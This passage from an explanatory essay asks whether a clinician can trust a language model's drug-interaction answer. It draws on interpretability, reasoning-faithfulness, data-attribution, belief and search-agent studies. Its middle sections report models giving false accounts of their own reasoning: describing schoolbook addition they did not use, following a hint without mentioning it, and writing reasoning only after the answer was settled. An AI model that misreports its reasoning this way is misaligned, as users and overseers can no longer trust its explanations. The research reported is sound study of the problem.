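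The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they chose to publish successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits behind even a few dozen words takes a person several hours, which is longer than the clinician can wait.

### Why a model answers when it could decline

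When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, features that promote replies such as "I can't answer that" become active by default. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it was sorry but had no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball, because features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the default features. When researchers boosted the familiar-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport for him, sometimes chess.

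The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently learned to recognise his name but not which papers he wrote.

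The researchers had to boost or suppress features far beyond their normal levels to get these effects, and boosting the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They think they have found only part of the mechanism. That part still plausibly explains how a model could give a confident answer without relevant knowledge. The researchers didn't test drug names, but if the mechanism works for drugs as it does for people, two familiar drug names could switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even if it had learned nothing about combining them.

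Some reliabilists think that Norman, the clairvoyant, lacks justification because he would have doubted his belief if he had been monitoring his own thinking properly. Claude 3.5 Haiku has something like a monitor, but it can respond to how familiar a name is when it should respond to whether the model has the answer.

### How the model adds, and how it says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

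The model described the way schools teach addition, which is not the method it used. It learned to add by predicting the results of sums and to explain addition by predicting explanations that people had written, and nothing in training made its explanations match its method. People often misreport their own reasons too. The model's answer still came from a sensible method that it could apply to other sums, so a model can explain an answer falsely even when a reliable process produced it.

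### What reasoning text and retrieval add

Reasoning text is more plausibly faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and then generates the answer with that text as part of its input. A model can write down an intermediate result and then use it, much as a person does with pencil and paper. Højer cites a proof that this lets a model compute things it otherwise couldn't. But he also cites an experiment in which nonsensical reasoning text improved performance on some tasks, so an improvement doesn't show that the model used the content of the text.

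Researchers have known for several years that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and found that models could follow a hint without mentioning it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this can happen. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer as 4. The model can't calculate that cosine. It worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then gave 4 as its answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, its working changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root, and wrong suggestions didn't change its answer.

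Retrieval also adds text to the input, but the text comes from outside the model, so it can contain things that weren't in the training data. Cohen and colleagues gave their ordinary model Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. It scored 86.1 out of 100 when the passages included the right evidence and 54.3 when they didn't. Some of that difference may be because evidence is easier to find for easy questions. The partner trained on placeholders scored 89.4 and 62.7 in the same two cases. It may have relied more on the passages because it had less parametric knowledge, which would mean that what a model has already learned can interfere with its use of what it retrieves. The models in these tests were far smaller than commercial ones.

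### Reasoning Theater

If a model can recall an answer before it writes anything, its reasoning text may come too late to affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, two large reasoning models from 2025 whose weights are public. Some of their four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, and others from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

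They tried to predict the model's final answer at many points in its reasoning, using three methods:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity so far.
- A forced answer, for which they cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once.
- A reader, in this case another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only the reasoning text so far and could reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

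On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the reader couldn't identify it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and mostly improved together.

To measure this, Boppana and colleagues divided the reasoning into steps of 5% of its length, compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose at each step, and averaged the differences. A result near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond with the probe, and 0.505 and 0.010 with forced answers instead. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227 with the probe, so some of its reasoning on hard questions also lagged behind an answer it had already reached.

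The likely explanation is that the weights often contain the answer to an MMLU question, and the model can retrieve it just by processing the question. For a hard science problem, the model must first work out intermediate results, and writing them down lets it use them. Results from smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 support this explanation. The probe could predict the largest model's MMLU answers early on, but for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model can therefore need to work out an answer that a larger one recalls.

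In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe predicted the model's final choice with more than 90% confidence before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They suggest it arises because training rewards these models mainly for correct final answers, with no comparable reward for being brief or disclosing an answer as soon as they reach it.

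"Performative" may be too harsh, because someone who remembers an answer can still have good reason to check it. The researchers tested how much the later text mattered by stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer. On MMLU, this cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. If the model was checking its answers in the omitted text, that checking rarely improved them.

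### When the text changes course

Reasoning text sometimes reverses direction, with a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong". Boppana and colleagues counted backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 522 MMLU questions. On 215 of the questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. The reasoning on those questions contained 0.020 of these events per step, compared with 0.045 on the rest.

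A change of course is therefore some evidence that the model hadn't settled on its answer from the start. According to the paper's abstract, such changes occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but the counts don't support this stronger claim. The most confident cases still had nearly half as many changes per step as the others.

Sometimes the text and the internal activity do change together. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2 first rose to 90%. Then the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe switched to the correct answer. But the researchers found that neither change consistently came first across models and tests. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, written reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe, while in GPT-OSS the written changes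 tended to come first. These patterns varied considerably with the choice of time window.

### Models rely on their reasoning more when they know less

Resck, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026) by editing models' reasoning text. They gave four models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less text for models to learn from. After a model had reasoned and answered, they replaced one word of its reasoning with a word of opposite meaning and measured whether its original answer became less probable, which would show that the answer depended on the text.

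For questions that mainly needed knowledge, such as those on medicine and world religions, the edit noticeably lowered the answer's probability in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. When an answer did depend on the text, the drop was about as large in both languages. For mathematics and logic, dependence did not increase overall in languages with less available text. Resck and colleagues suggest that models use their reasoning when they can't recall an answer, whereas a calculation has to be worked through in any language.

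They admit that they haven't established this mechanism. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and produced usable reasoning and answers for only 35% of the questions in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English. Still, Boppana and colleagues used different methods on much larger models, and both sets of results suggest that the more relevant information a model already has, the less its answer depends on the reasoning it writes. That reasoning is therefore least likely to have produced the answer when the question is a familiar one, such as an English question about two well-known drugs.

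The clinician can't use the model's confidence to tell when the text mattered. Models were less confident in the languages where they relied more on their reasoning, but within any one language, their less confident answers didn't depend on it more than their other answers did.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Someone with access to the training data could try to recover the model's sources afterwards, most simply by searching for matching words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest passages shared between a model's output and its training text. A match shows that the words were available to the model, but not that they affected the answer. A short answer such as "yes" will match almost everything.

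Influence functions aim at the cause. They estimate how much less probable an answer would have been if developers had trained the model without a particular example. If z is the training example and a is the answer, the estimate is

influence(z, a) = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's prediction error, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest as the weights change, and H describes how the directions themselves change nearby. The score is high when adjusting the weights to predict the example better would also make the answer more probable.

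Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations by training small models with and without the examples that carried a given fact or grammatical pattern. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. They cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Another study found that an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact.

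These results don't necessarily mean that influence functions fail. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that influential examples can support an answer by teaching the model about the names or the type of relation involved, without stating the fact. The passages that contributed most to the clinician's yes might include hundreds of reassuring sentences about other drugs. A list of them would accurately show what led to the answer but wouldn't help anyone check it. If the model generalised from many examples together, there may be no small set of sources to recover.

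Researchers can check a tracing result directly only by retraining the model without the examples in question. This took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar. Different tracing methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want. A hospital that received a list of sources from a vendor would need to know how the vendor chose its tracing method.

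### What a visible trace is evidence of

If the clinician's question needs only recall, missing reasoning text is hardly evidence against the answer, since DeepSeek-R1 had usually settled on its answer to such questions before it wrote anything. Missing reasoning text is much more worrying if she asks how to adjust five drugs for a patient with failing kidneys, because few people will have written about that exact combination and the model would have to work the answer out. In either case, she cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model recalled a fact about the drugs or only recognised their names.

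If the model supplies reasoning text, she can check the claims in it. Suppose she reads there that one drug blocks the enzyme that clears the other. She can look that up, and if it is true, she has a reason to be careful, whether or not the claim affected the model's answer. The text is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer, especially on a familiar subject.

If the model searched, the hospital could test whether its answer depended on a page in the log. It would reverse the page's conclusion about the two drugs and run the question again. If the answer changes from yes to no, the original answer probably depended on the page. If the answer is still yes, it probably came from the weights. That needn't be a fault, because a model that has learned a lot about two common drugs may be right to disregard a page that contradicts everything else written about them.

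## How does a model's route to an answer differ from a person's?

A pharmacist who dismisses a page that contradicts her training does so because she believes the two drugs are safe together. It is less clear that a belief explains why a model dismisses the same page. Philosophers usually apply the word "justified" to beliefs. If models have no beliefs, we can still assess the answer and the clinician's reliance on it, but the model has nothing that could be justified in the ordinary sense.

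### Does a model have beliefs?

Keeping track of the truth might help a language model predict text, even though training rewards only the prediction. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people keep track of the truth about many things because it helped them do that. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this comparison in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in reply to sceptics who often argue that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next token. They say this argument confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward.

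We can often find out what a person believes by offering her a choice of bets. If she would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. A model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activity much more easily than a person's, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They count such a state as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

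Accuracy means that the state usually marks true sentences as true, at least on subjects we would expect the model to have learned. True sentences on these subjects tend to share many other properties, such as being easy to confirm online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe that identified true sentences more than 80% of the time. Its test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give.

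Coherence means that the marks fit together. A model that marks "these drugs are safe together" as true should mark the negation as false, and naming the drugs in reverse order should make no difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, a coherent believer is sure that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, though nobody knows which. Coherence isn't enough either, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent.

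Uniformity requires the same internal pattern to mark truth on every subject, from drug interactions to the locations of cities. Use requires that pattern to affect what the model writes. A probe might find a perfect record of which drugs interact, but if that record had no effect on the model's answers, it wouldn't function as beliefs do in people.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided against it because it is hard to work out what a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the internet. A state could therefore meet all their conditions and still not be justified. For example, a model might learn from thousands of advertisements to mark the two drugs as safe. If the advertisements happened to be right, the model's belief would be accurate but poorly supported.

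One definition in *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a model believes a claim only if it also believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that conflicts with it. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but names Hamburg when the sentence is reworded would fail. Every person would fail too, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The paper's looser definition requires only that the model give the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives, and the clinician's model may well meet it.

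Other philosophers think we should look only at behaviour. On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, which he calls superficialism, whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in what it says and does, not on what it is made of. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for such patterns in four families of models, including GPT-5-mini. They asked each model to choose between two options described by four attributes. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither drug was better on all four.

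Freedman and Toni used 400 of these problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They then predicted each model's choices on 100 new problems and were right 80.4% of the time, across versions about drugs, public policies and software. A rule that weighted every attribute equally was about 11% less accurate. When they replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it as the deciding factor in at most 0.3% of cases.

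The models' choices were therefore far from random, and Freedman and Toni take this as evidence of a weak kind of belief, limited to decisions like these. But a tendency to put safety ahead of durability is closer to a preference than to a belief about any particular drug. We would learn more about the clinician's model by checking whether it gave the same verdict on her two drugs however she worded the question, and whether its answers to related questions, such as what dose to give, were consistent with that verdict.

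A third approach describes what models know without attributing beliefs to them. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) points out that we say a textbook contains knowledge without supposing that it believes anything, and he proposes talking about models the same way. He thinks believing involves committing to a claim while uncertain about it, which neither a book nor a model does. DeVilling's proposal to judge outputs as claims, by whether their force matches the evidence, also has the advantage of not assuming that models have beliefs.

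Unlike a textbook, whose words are fixed before we open it, a model computes its answer when we ask a question. Researchers can sometimes change that computation to find out what the answer depended on. We can therefore ask whether the model's yes to the clinician depended on pharmacology or on how often such questions get a yes, whether or not we call that answer a belief.

### Seven contrasts

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argue that people and models reach similar answers by entirely different routes. They divide human judgement into seven stages and contrast each with what a model does.

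| Contrast | A person | A model, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | starts from the senses and from other people's tone and gestures | starts from text |
| Parsing | sees a situation, with objects, people and possible threats | splits a string of characters into tokens |
| Experience | draws on remembered events, learned concepts and an early grasp of objects and minds | draws on statistical associations |
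| Motivation | has emotions and goals that direct attention | has no aims of its own |
| Causality | reasons about causes and about what would otherwise have happened | relies on correlations |
| Metacognition | notices uncertainty and can withhold judgement | must always produce an output |
| Value | judges in the light of values and real consequences | predicts probable words |

Some of these differences are hard to dispute. If the clinician pastes in a transcript of her conversation with the patient, the model doesn't receive the sound of his slurred speech. It also has no memory of a patient who bled after taking the same two drugs.

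The three researchers go further and deny that models form beliefs at all. In their view, a model can distinguish which continuations of a text are more likely, but not which are true. They add that giving it a search tool makes it more convincing without making it know more. They coin the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces weighing evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They think this harm occurs even when the answers are accurate.

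Their argument about beliefs has the weakness that Herrmann and Levinstein identified. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, but it might calculate them partly from an internal state that tracks the truth. We have to look inside the model to find out, and the evidence from doing so already makes two of the seven contrasts look too strong.

The familiarity features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku help determine whether it answers or declines, and experiments that let models abstain also suggest that their internal confidence affects whether they do. These findings count against the three researchers' view that a model has no internal signal of uncertainty on which to base the words "I'm not sure". A model's signals can be poor without being absent, and people's signals fail too, as when a pilot short of oxygen feels clear-headed.

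In the same researchers' preeclampsia experiment, a model used a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned to choose which symptom to ask about. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only matching surface features of the question, though it doesn't prove that the model understands what causes preeclampsia. It also poses a problem for Broersen, who argues that chatbots don't act on the knowledge they display and that more training won't change this.

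### People misreport their reasons too

Critics of language models often point out that a model's explanation of its answer may be false. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that the same is true of people. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, they cited qualities of the stockings. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

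Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an onlooker would. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it added two numbers by one method but then described the method schools teach.

Freedman and Toni similarly asked models, after each choice, which attribute had mattered most. The models' answers matched the attribute that best explained the choice, according to weights Freedman and Toni had estimated, only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties. In the quarter of cases where two attributes contributed almost equally, the mismatch rate was 42.0%, compared with only 11.0% where one attribute was clearly dominant.

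Freedman and Toni also tested whether their statistical estimate or the model's explanation was more accurate when the two conflicted. In 314 such cases, they removed the information about one attribute and asked the model again. Removing the attribute their estimate had identified changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The models' explanations were therefore informative but less accurate than the statistical estimates. Turning on reasoning improved the match between the two for three of the four model families and worsened it for the fourth.

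Nisbett and Wilson accepted, however, that people know many private facts about themselves, such as what they were paying attention to and what has happened to them. A pharmacist might be wrong about why she trusts one reference book more than another, but she can usually say whether she opened it this morning. The output of the clinician's model can describe a search that appears in its current input. If the answer comes from the model's weights, there is no search to describe, and a claim to have checked the literature would be only a plausible sentence.

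### When to trust intuition

Experts also give fast, confident answers that they can't explain. Some experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests show it, and at first they can't say how they know. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals, discussed such cases in a 2009 paper. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had enough practice, with adequate feedback, to learn those cues.

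Nurses and chess players can develop reliable intuitions because their work can offer both stable cues and the chance to learn them. People who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead can't, however long they practise, because their subjects offer too few stable cues. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is reliable, since people feel sure of intuitions that they had no chance to learn.

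Whether the first condition is met depends on the question, not on who answers it. Whether two drugs interact depends largely on how the body absorbs and clears them, which is regular enough to learn. How one unusual patient will respond may not be regular enough. For a model, the text it learned from must also be regular, which is more likely for a common pair of drugs than for a rare one.

Training gives a model far more practice than any pharmacist could get, with immediate and exact feedback. But in the first stage of training, that feedback is about which word came next, not what happened to a patient. Later training on checked answers does give feedback about the truth, but when raters can't check an answer, their ratings reflect how convincing they find it.

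Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein recall an early twentieth-century doctor who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. If raters prefer a confident yes and can't find out about the patients it harms, their feedback will likewise reinforce a model's yes when it is wrong.

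Pharmacists don't always meet the second condition either. A pharmacist who approves a prescription often never learns whether the patient bled. For rare interactions, a pharmacist's quick yes may rest on as little useful feedback as the model's. Kahneman and Klein noted that real experts tend to be skilled at only some of the tasks in their profession, and don't always know the limits of their skill. The clinician should expect the same of a model, and should want to see its record on questions like hers.

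### Choosing evidence and using it

One way to compare people and models is to have both gather evidence from scratch. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game to do this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. It has four buttons, and each press shows either red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and must then say which button is the odd one out. Some buttons are blocked on some turns. The presses earn no reward, so they are useful only as evidence.

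At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the odd one. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | red) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.375.

A second red from A raises this to about 0.52. If the first press had shown green instead, the chance for A would have dropped to about 0.06. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be the odd one, and to name the most likely button at the end. A player who does this wins only 67.8% of games on average because the evidence is sometimes misleading.

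Guiomar and colleagues recruited 50 people, 46 of whom completed 100 games each, and gave a text version of the game to a wide range of models. People won about 61% of their games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The researchers then calculated how often each person or model would have won with the same presses but a perfect final choice. The gap between that figure and 67.8% measures what a player lost by choosing poor evidence, and the rest of the shortfall comes from using the evidence badly.

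People lost 1.5 percentage points by choosing poor evidence and 5.8 by using evidence badly. Models that reasoned at length lost more through their choice of evidence (5.1 points on average) than through their use of it (2.9). Several of these models matched or beat people at the final choice. Every model was worse than people at choosing what to press, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of the conditions tested.

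Longer reasoning mostly helped models use evidence. In the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested with both short and long reasoning, longer reasoning reduced losses at the final choice by 10.9 points but losses from poor button presses by only 3.0. Without long reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because one open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more reasoning when choosing a button than when making the final choice.

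Longer reasoning can also help a model switch its choice when the evidence changes. In one game played by gpt-oss-20b, the evidence favoured button C until about the eleventh press and then favoured A. With long reasoning, the model's internal activity moved from a pattern associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A a few presses after the evidence shifted, while with short reasoning it stayed near the C pattern until the end. Guiomar and colleagues describe the link between activity and choice as correlational, since they didn't alter the activity to see whether the choice changed.

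People's advantage may come partly from the game's rules, which reward players for repeatedly testing the button they already favour. People tend to test their hypotheses this way anyway, and they might do worse in a game that rewarded testing the alternatives. The game also needs no background knowledge, so it has little bearing on answers a model recalls from its weights. It is more relevant to a model with a search tool, which may weigh the pages it finds quite well but still run the wrong searches. The clinician will then read a sensible summary of the wrong evidence.

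### Differences that bear on justification

Everything a model learned from text is something a person chose to write down, whereas a pharmacist can also look at the patient and discover from experience that she was wrong. This difference matters less for the clinician's question than it might seem, because pharmacists also learn most drug interactions from books. It matters more when the patient doesn't match what the books describe and the clinician doesn't think to tell the model.

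People can also learn from an error. A pharmacist who approves a dangerous pair of drugs and learns of the harm is unlikely to approve that pair again. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but as Herrmann and Levinstein note, each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Some products now save notes between conversations, but the weights stay the same until developers retrain the model, so the next clinician may get the same wrong answer. But when developers correct an error, they correct it for every hospital using the model at once, whereas each pharmacist must learn separately.

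People usually work harder when more depends on the answer, as Nagel observed, so consequences affect them even before they make a mistake. A model has nothing of its own to lose, but for a reliabilist this counts against its answer only if it makes the answer less accurate. A careful training procedure could make a model check drug questions more thoroughly than a tired pharmacist would. Virtue theorists, who think knowledge must come from an effort to reach the truth, will find the reliabilist view harder to accept. Fierro and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to test a model for such an effort.

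The pharmacist and the model may both be unable to identify the source of their claim that the two drugs are safe. But people often remember something about where they learned a fact, such as a lecturer's name or the year they took the course. If a journal retracts the main trial, a pharmacist who remembers relying on it has a reason to reconsider. A model might find the retraction in a search and still be unable to identify which of its other answers depended on that trial.

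## Do models notice when they have too little evidence?

A retraction weakens a belief based on forty trials less than a belief based on two. The clinician can't tell from the model's 97% how much evidence is behind it. A good model would at least keep track of this, so that it could search, hedge or decline to answer when it had too little evidence. Researchers have tested several parts of this ability, but with coins, trivia and share prices rather than drugs.

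### Probability and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the probability of a claim doesn't reflect the amount of evidence it is based on, which he called the weight of the evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight.

Suppose one coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses and another has landed heads 70 times in 100. If we estimate each coin's chance of heads from its proportion of heads, we get 0.7 for both. If each coin then lands tails ten times in a row, the first estimate drops to 7/20, or 0.35, so we should now expect tails, while the second drops only to 70/110, or about 0.64.

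Before those tails came up, someone who had to bet on the next toss should have valued the two coins equally. Weight matters if she can see a few more tosses before she bets, because they could easily change her mind about the first coin but not about the second. An infallible pharmacist would be equally worth calling whatever the weight, because he would settle the clinician's question. But a quick search that finds one or two more reports is far more likely to change the clinician's mind if the 97% comes from thirty patients than if it comes from thirty thousand.

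Counting documents is a poor way to measure the weight of evidence. A thousand web pages that repeat the result of one trial add almost no evidence to that trial. Language models are at particular risk of mistaking repetition for evidence, because their recall depends on how often two names appear together in the training text, and copies increase that frequency as much as independent studies do.

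### How many tosses is an estimate worth?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a way to measure weight in language models. They start from an ideal observer who at first considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, this observer's probability of heads on the next toss is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula gives slightly different figures from the raw proportions, but the ten tails still move the first coin much further than the second.

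The researchers gave a model evidence about a coin, added sixteen new tosses and asked for an estimate. They repeated this with different proportions of heads in the old evidence (π) and the new (κ), and fitted the equation

estimate = c + aπ + Sκ.

Here a measures how strongly the old evidence still affects the estimate, and S measures the effect of the new tosses. With m new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

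w = m × a / S.

An ideal observer who has seen 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82. The old evidence therefore has 4 times the influence of the new, so its weight is 16 × 4 = 64, which matches the number of old tosses. If it had only twice the influence, its weight would be 32.

Li and colleagues presented the same 64 tosses either as a full list of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. They also varied the question, asking either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely the next toss was to be heads. An ideal observer's weight would be 64 in every case, but the presentation and the question made a large difference when the models answered without reasoning first.

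| Model | Hundred tosses: list | Hundred tosses: count | Next toss: list | Next toss: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine open models tested treated 64 tosses as if they were between 20 and 53 tosses when the results were given as a list, and between 9 and 151 when they were given as a count. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest, which had 8 billion weights.

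Two estimates can be nearly equal and still respond differently to new evidence. In six of the models, the researchers picked out cases where the list and the count had produced estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In five of the six, the two estimates moved by clearly different amounts. The count made the estimate easier to move in four models and harder in one, so no single correction would fix the problem.

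Reasoning largely fixed this. When allowed to reason, three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given as a list or a count. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, which may be why it did well.

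Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the weight of their evidence afresh each time from the text they are given, rather than storing a running total. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they stopped the later parts of the computation from using the first 48 of 64 tosses. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48, so a stored total should still have reflected all 64. But the first 48 tosses kept only 29% of their weight.

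They also altered the internal activity of two small models so that, when continuing the list of tosses, the models gave heads the probability that a different list would have produced. The estimates the models stated when asked hardly changed. Sixteen new tosses undid most of the change in the continuation, while a neutral passage about a town library left it in place. The small models thus made the new prediction with almost none of the support that real tosses would have given it. But in the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the change lasted about as well as a prediction from real tosses and also shifted the stated estimate.

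These experiments concern evidence in the model's input, and the clinician's question contained none. If the suggestion is right, a model that answers from its weights has no text to reread and may be poor at judging how much evidence supported its yes, but Li and colleagues didn't test knowledge from training. A hospital could adapt their method by adding invented reports of bleeding to the question and counting how many it took to change the answer from yes to no. Changing the answer should take many more reports for a thoroughly studied pair of drugs than for an obscure one.

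### When search agents stop

A search agent is a model that alternates between reasoning, searching and reading results until it gives an answer. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the SeekBench benchmark to study when such agents stop searching. They counted search results as good evidence only if the results were clear and seemed to contain the answer. Ideally, an agent would search until it had good evidence and then answer.

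Shao and colleagues analysed 28,493 runs on seven sets of general-knowledge questions. All the agents used the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and now dated. The untrained version answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of runs. That rate averaged 35.3% across four versions that other researchers had trained to search. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues say that trained agents answered overconfidently before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, but they don't explain why this figure is so much higher. The 35.3% is the safer figure because they define exactly what it measures.

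When the trained agents answered with good evidence, they were right 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. The agents could seldom make up for a poor search from memory, because the researchers had removed any question that an agent could answer correctly without searching. The test is therefore less relevant to the clinician's question if her two drugs are well known.

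The measure may also be too lenient. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled the results and was instructed to judge them against the agent's search query, not the original question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. If an agent searched for the director's name and found it, its evidence would count as good by this standard, even if it then guessed the birthplace.

After training, the agents answered less hastily but were no better at reasoning from what they found. The untrained model, given a few worked examples in its prompt, supported 27% of its reasoning steps with retrieved evidence, more than any trained agent did. Agents whose first results were poor recovered fastest when they refined the query or asked a follow-up question, while repeating the query barely helped.

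An agent can also fail to stop when it has enough evidence. The untrained agent found good evidence but gave no answer in 3.0% of runs, compared with 8.5% for the trained agents. Search-R1 was the least likely of the trained agents to answer too soon but the most likely to fail in this way, at 18.7%. Its developers had apparently made the first fault less common but the second more common.

Shao and colleagues give one example of an agent searching after the answer is settled. The agent had to say who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It found a page stating that the comedian Jack Dee won the first series in 2001. It then wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched again, and answered Jack Dee. They mark this answer as correct and call the extra searches unnecessary. But other channels showed the 2001 series, and Channel 5 only took over the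 programme in 2011. The agent was right to wonder which series was meant, and should have looked harder. A clinician could make the same mistake by relying on a clear, authoritative page about a different dose of the same drug.

### Settling early

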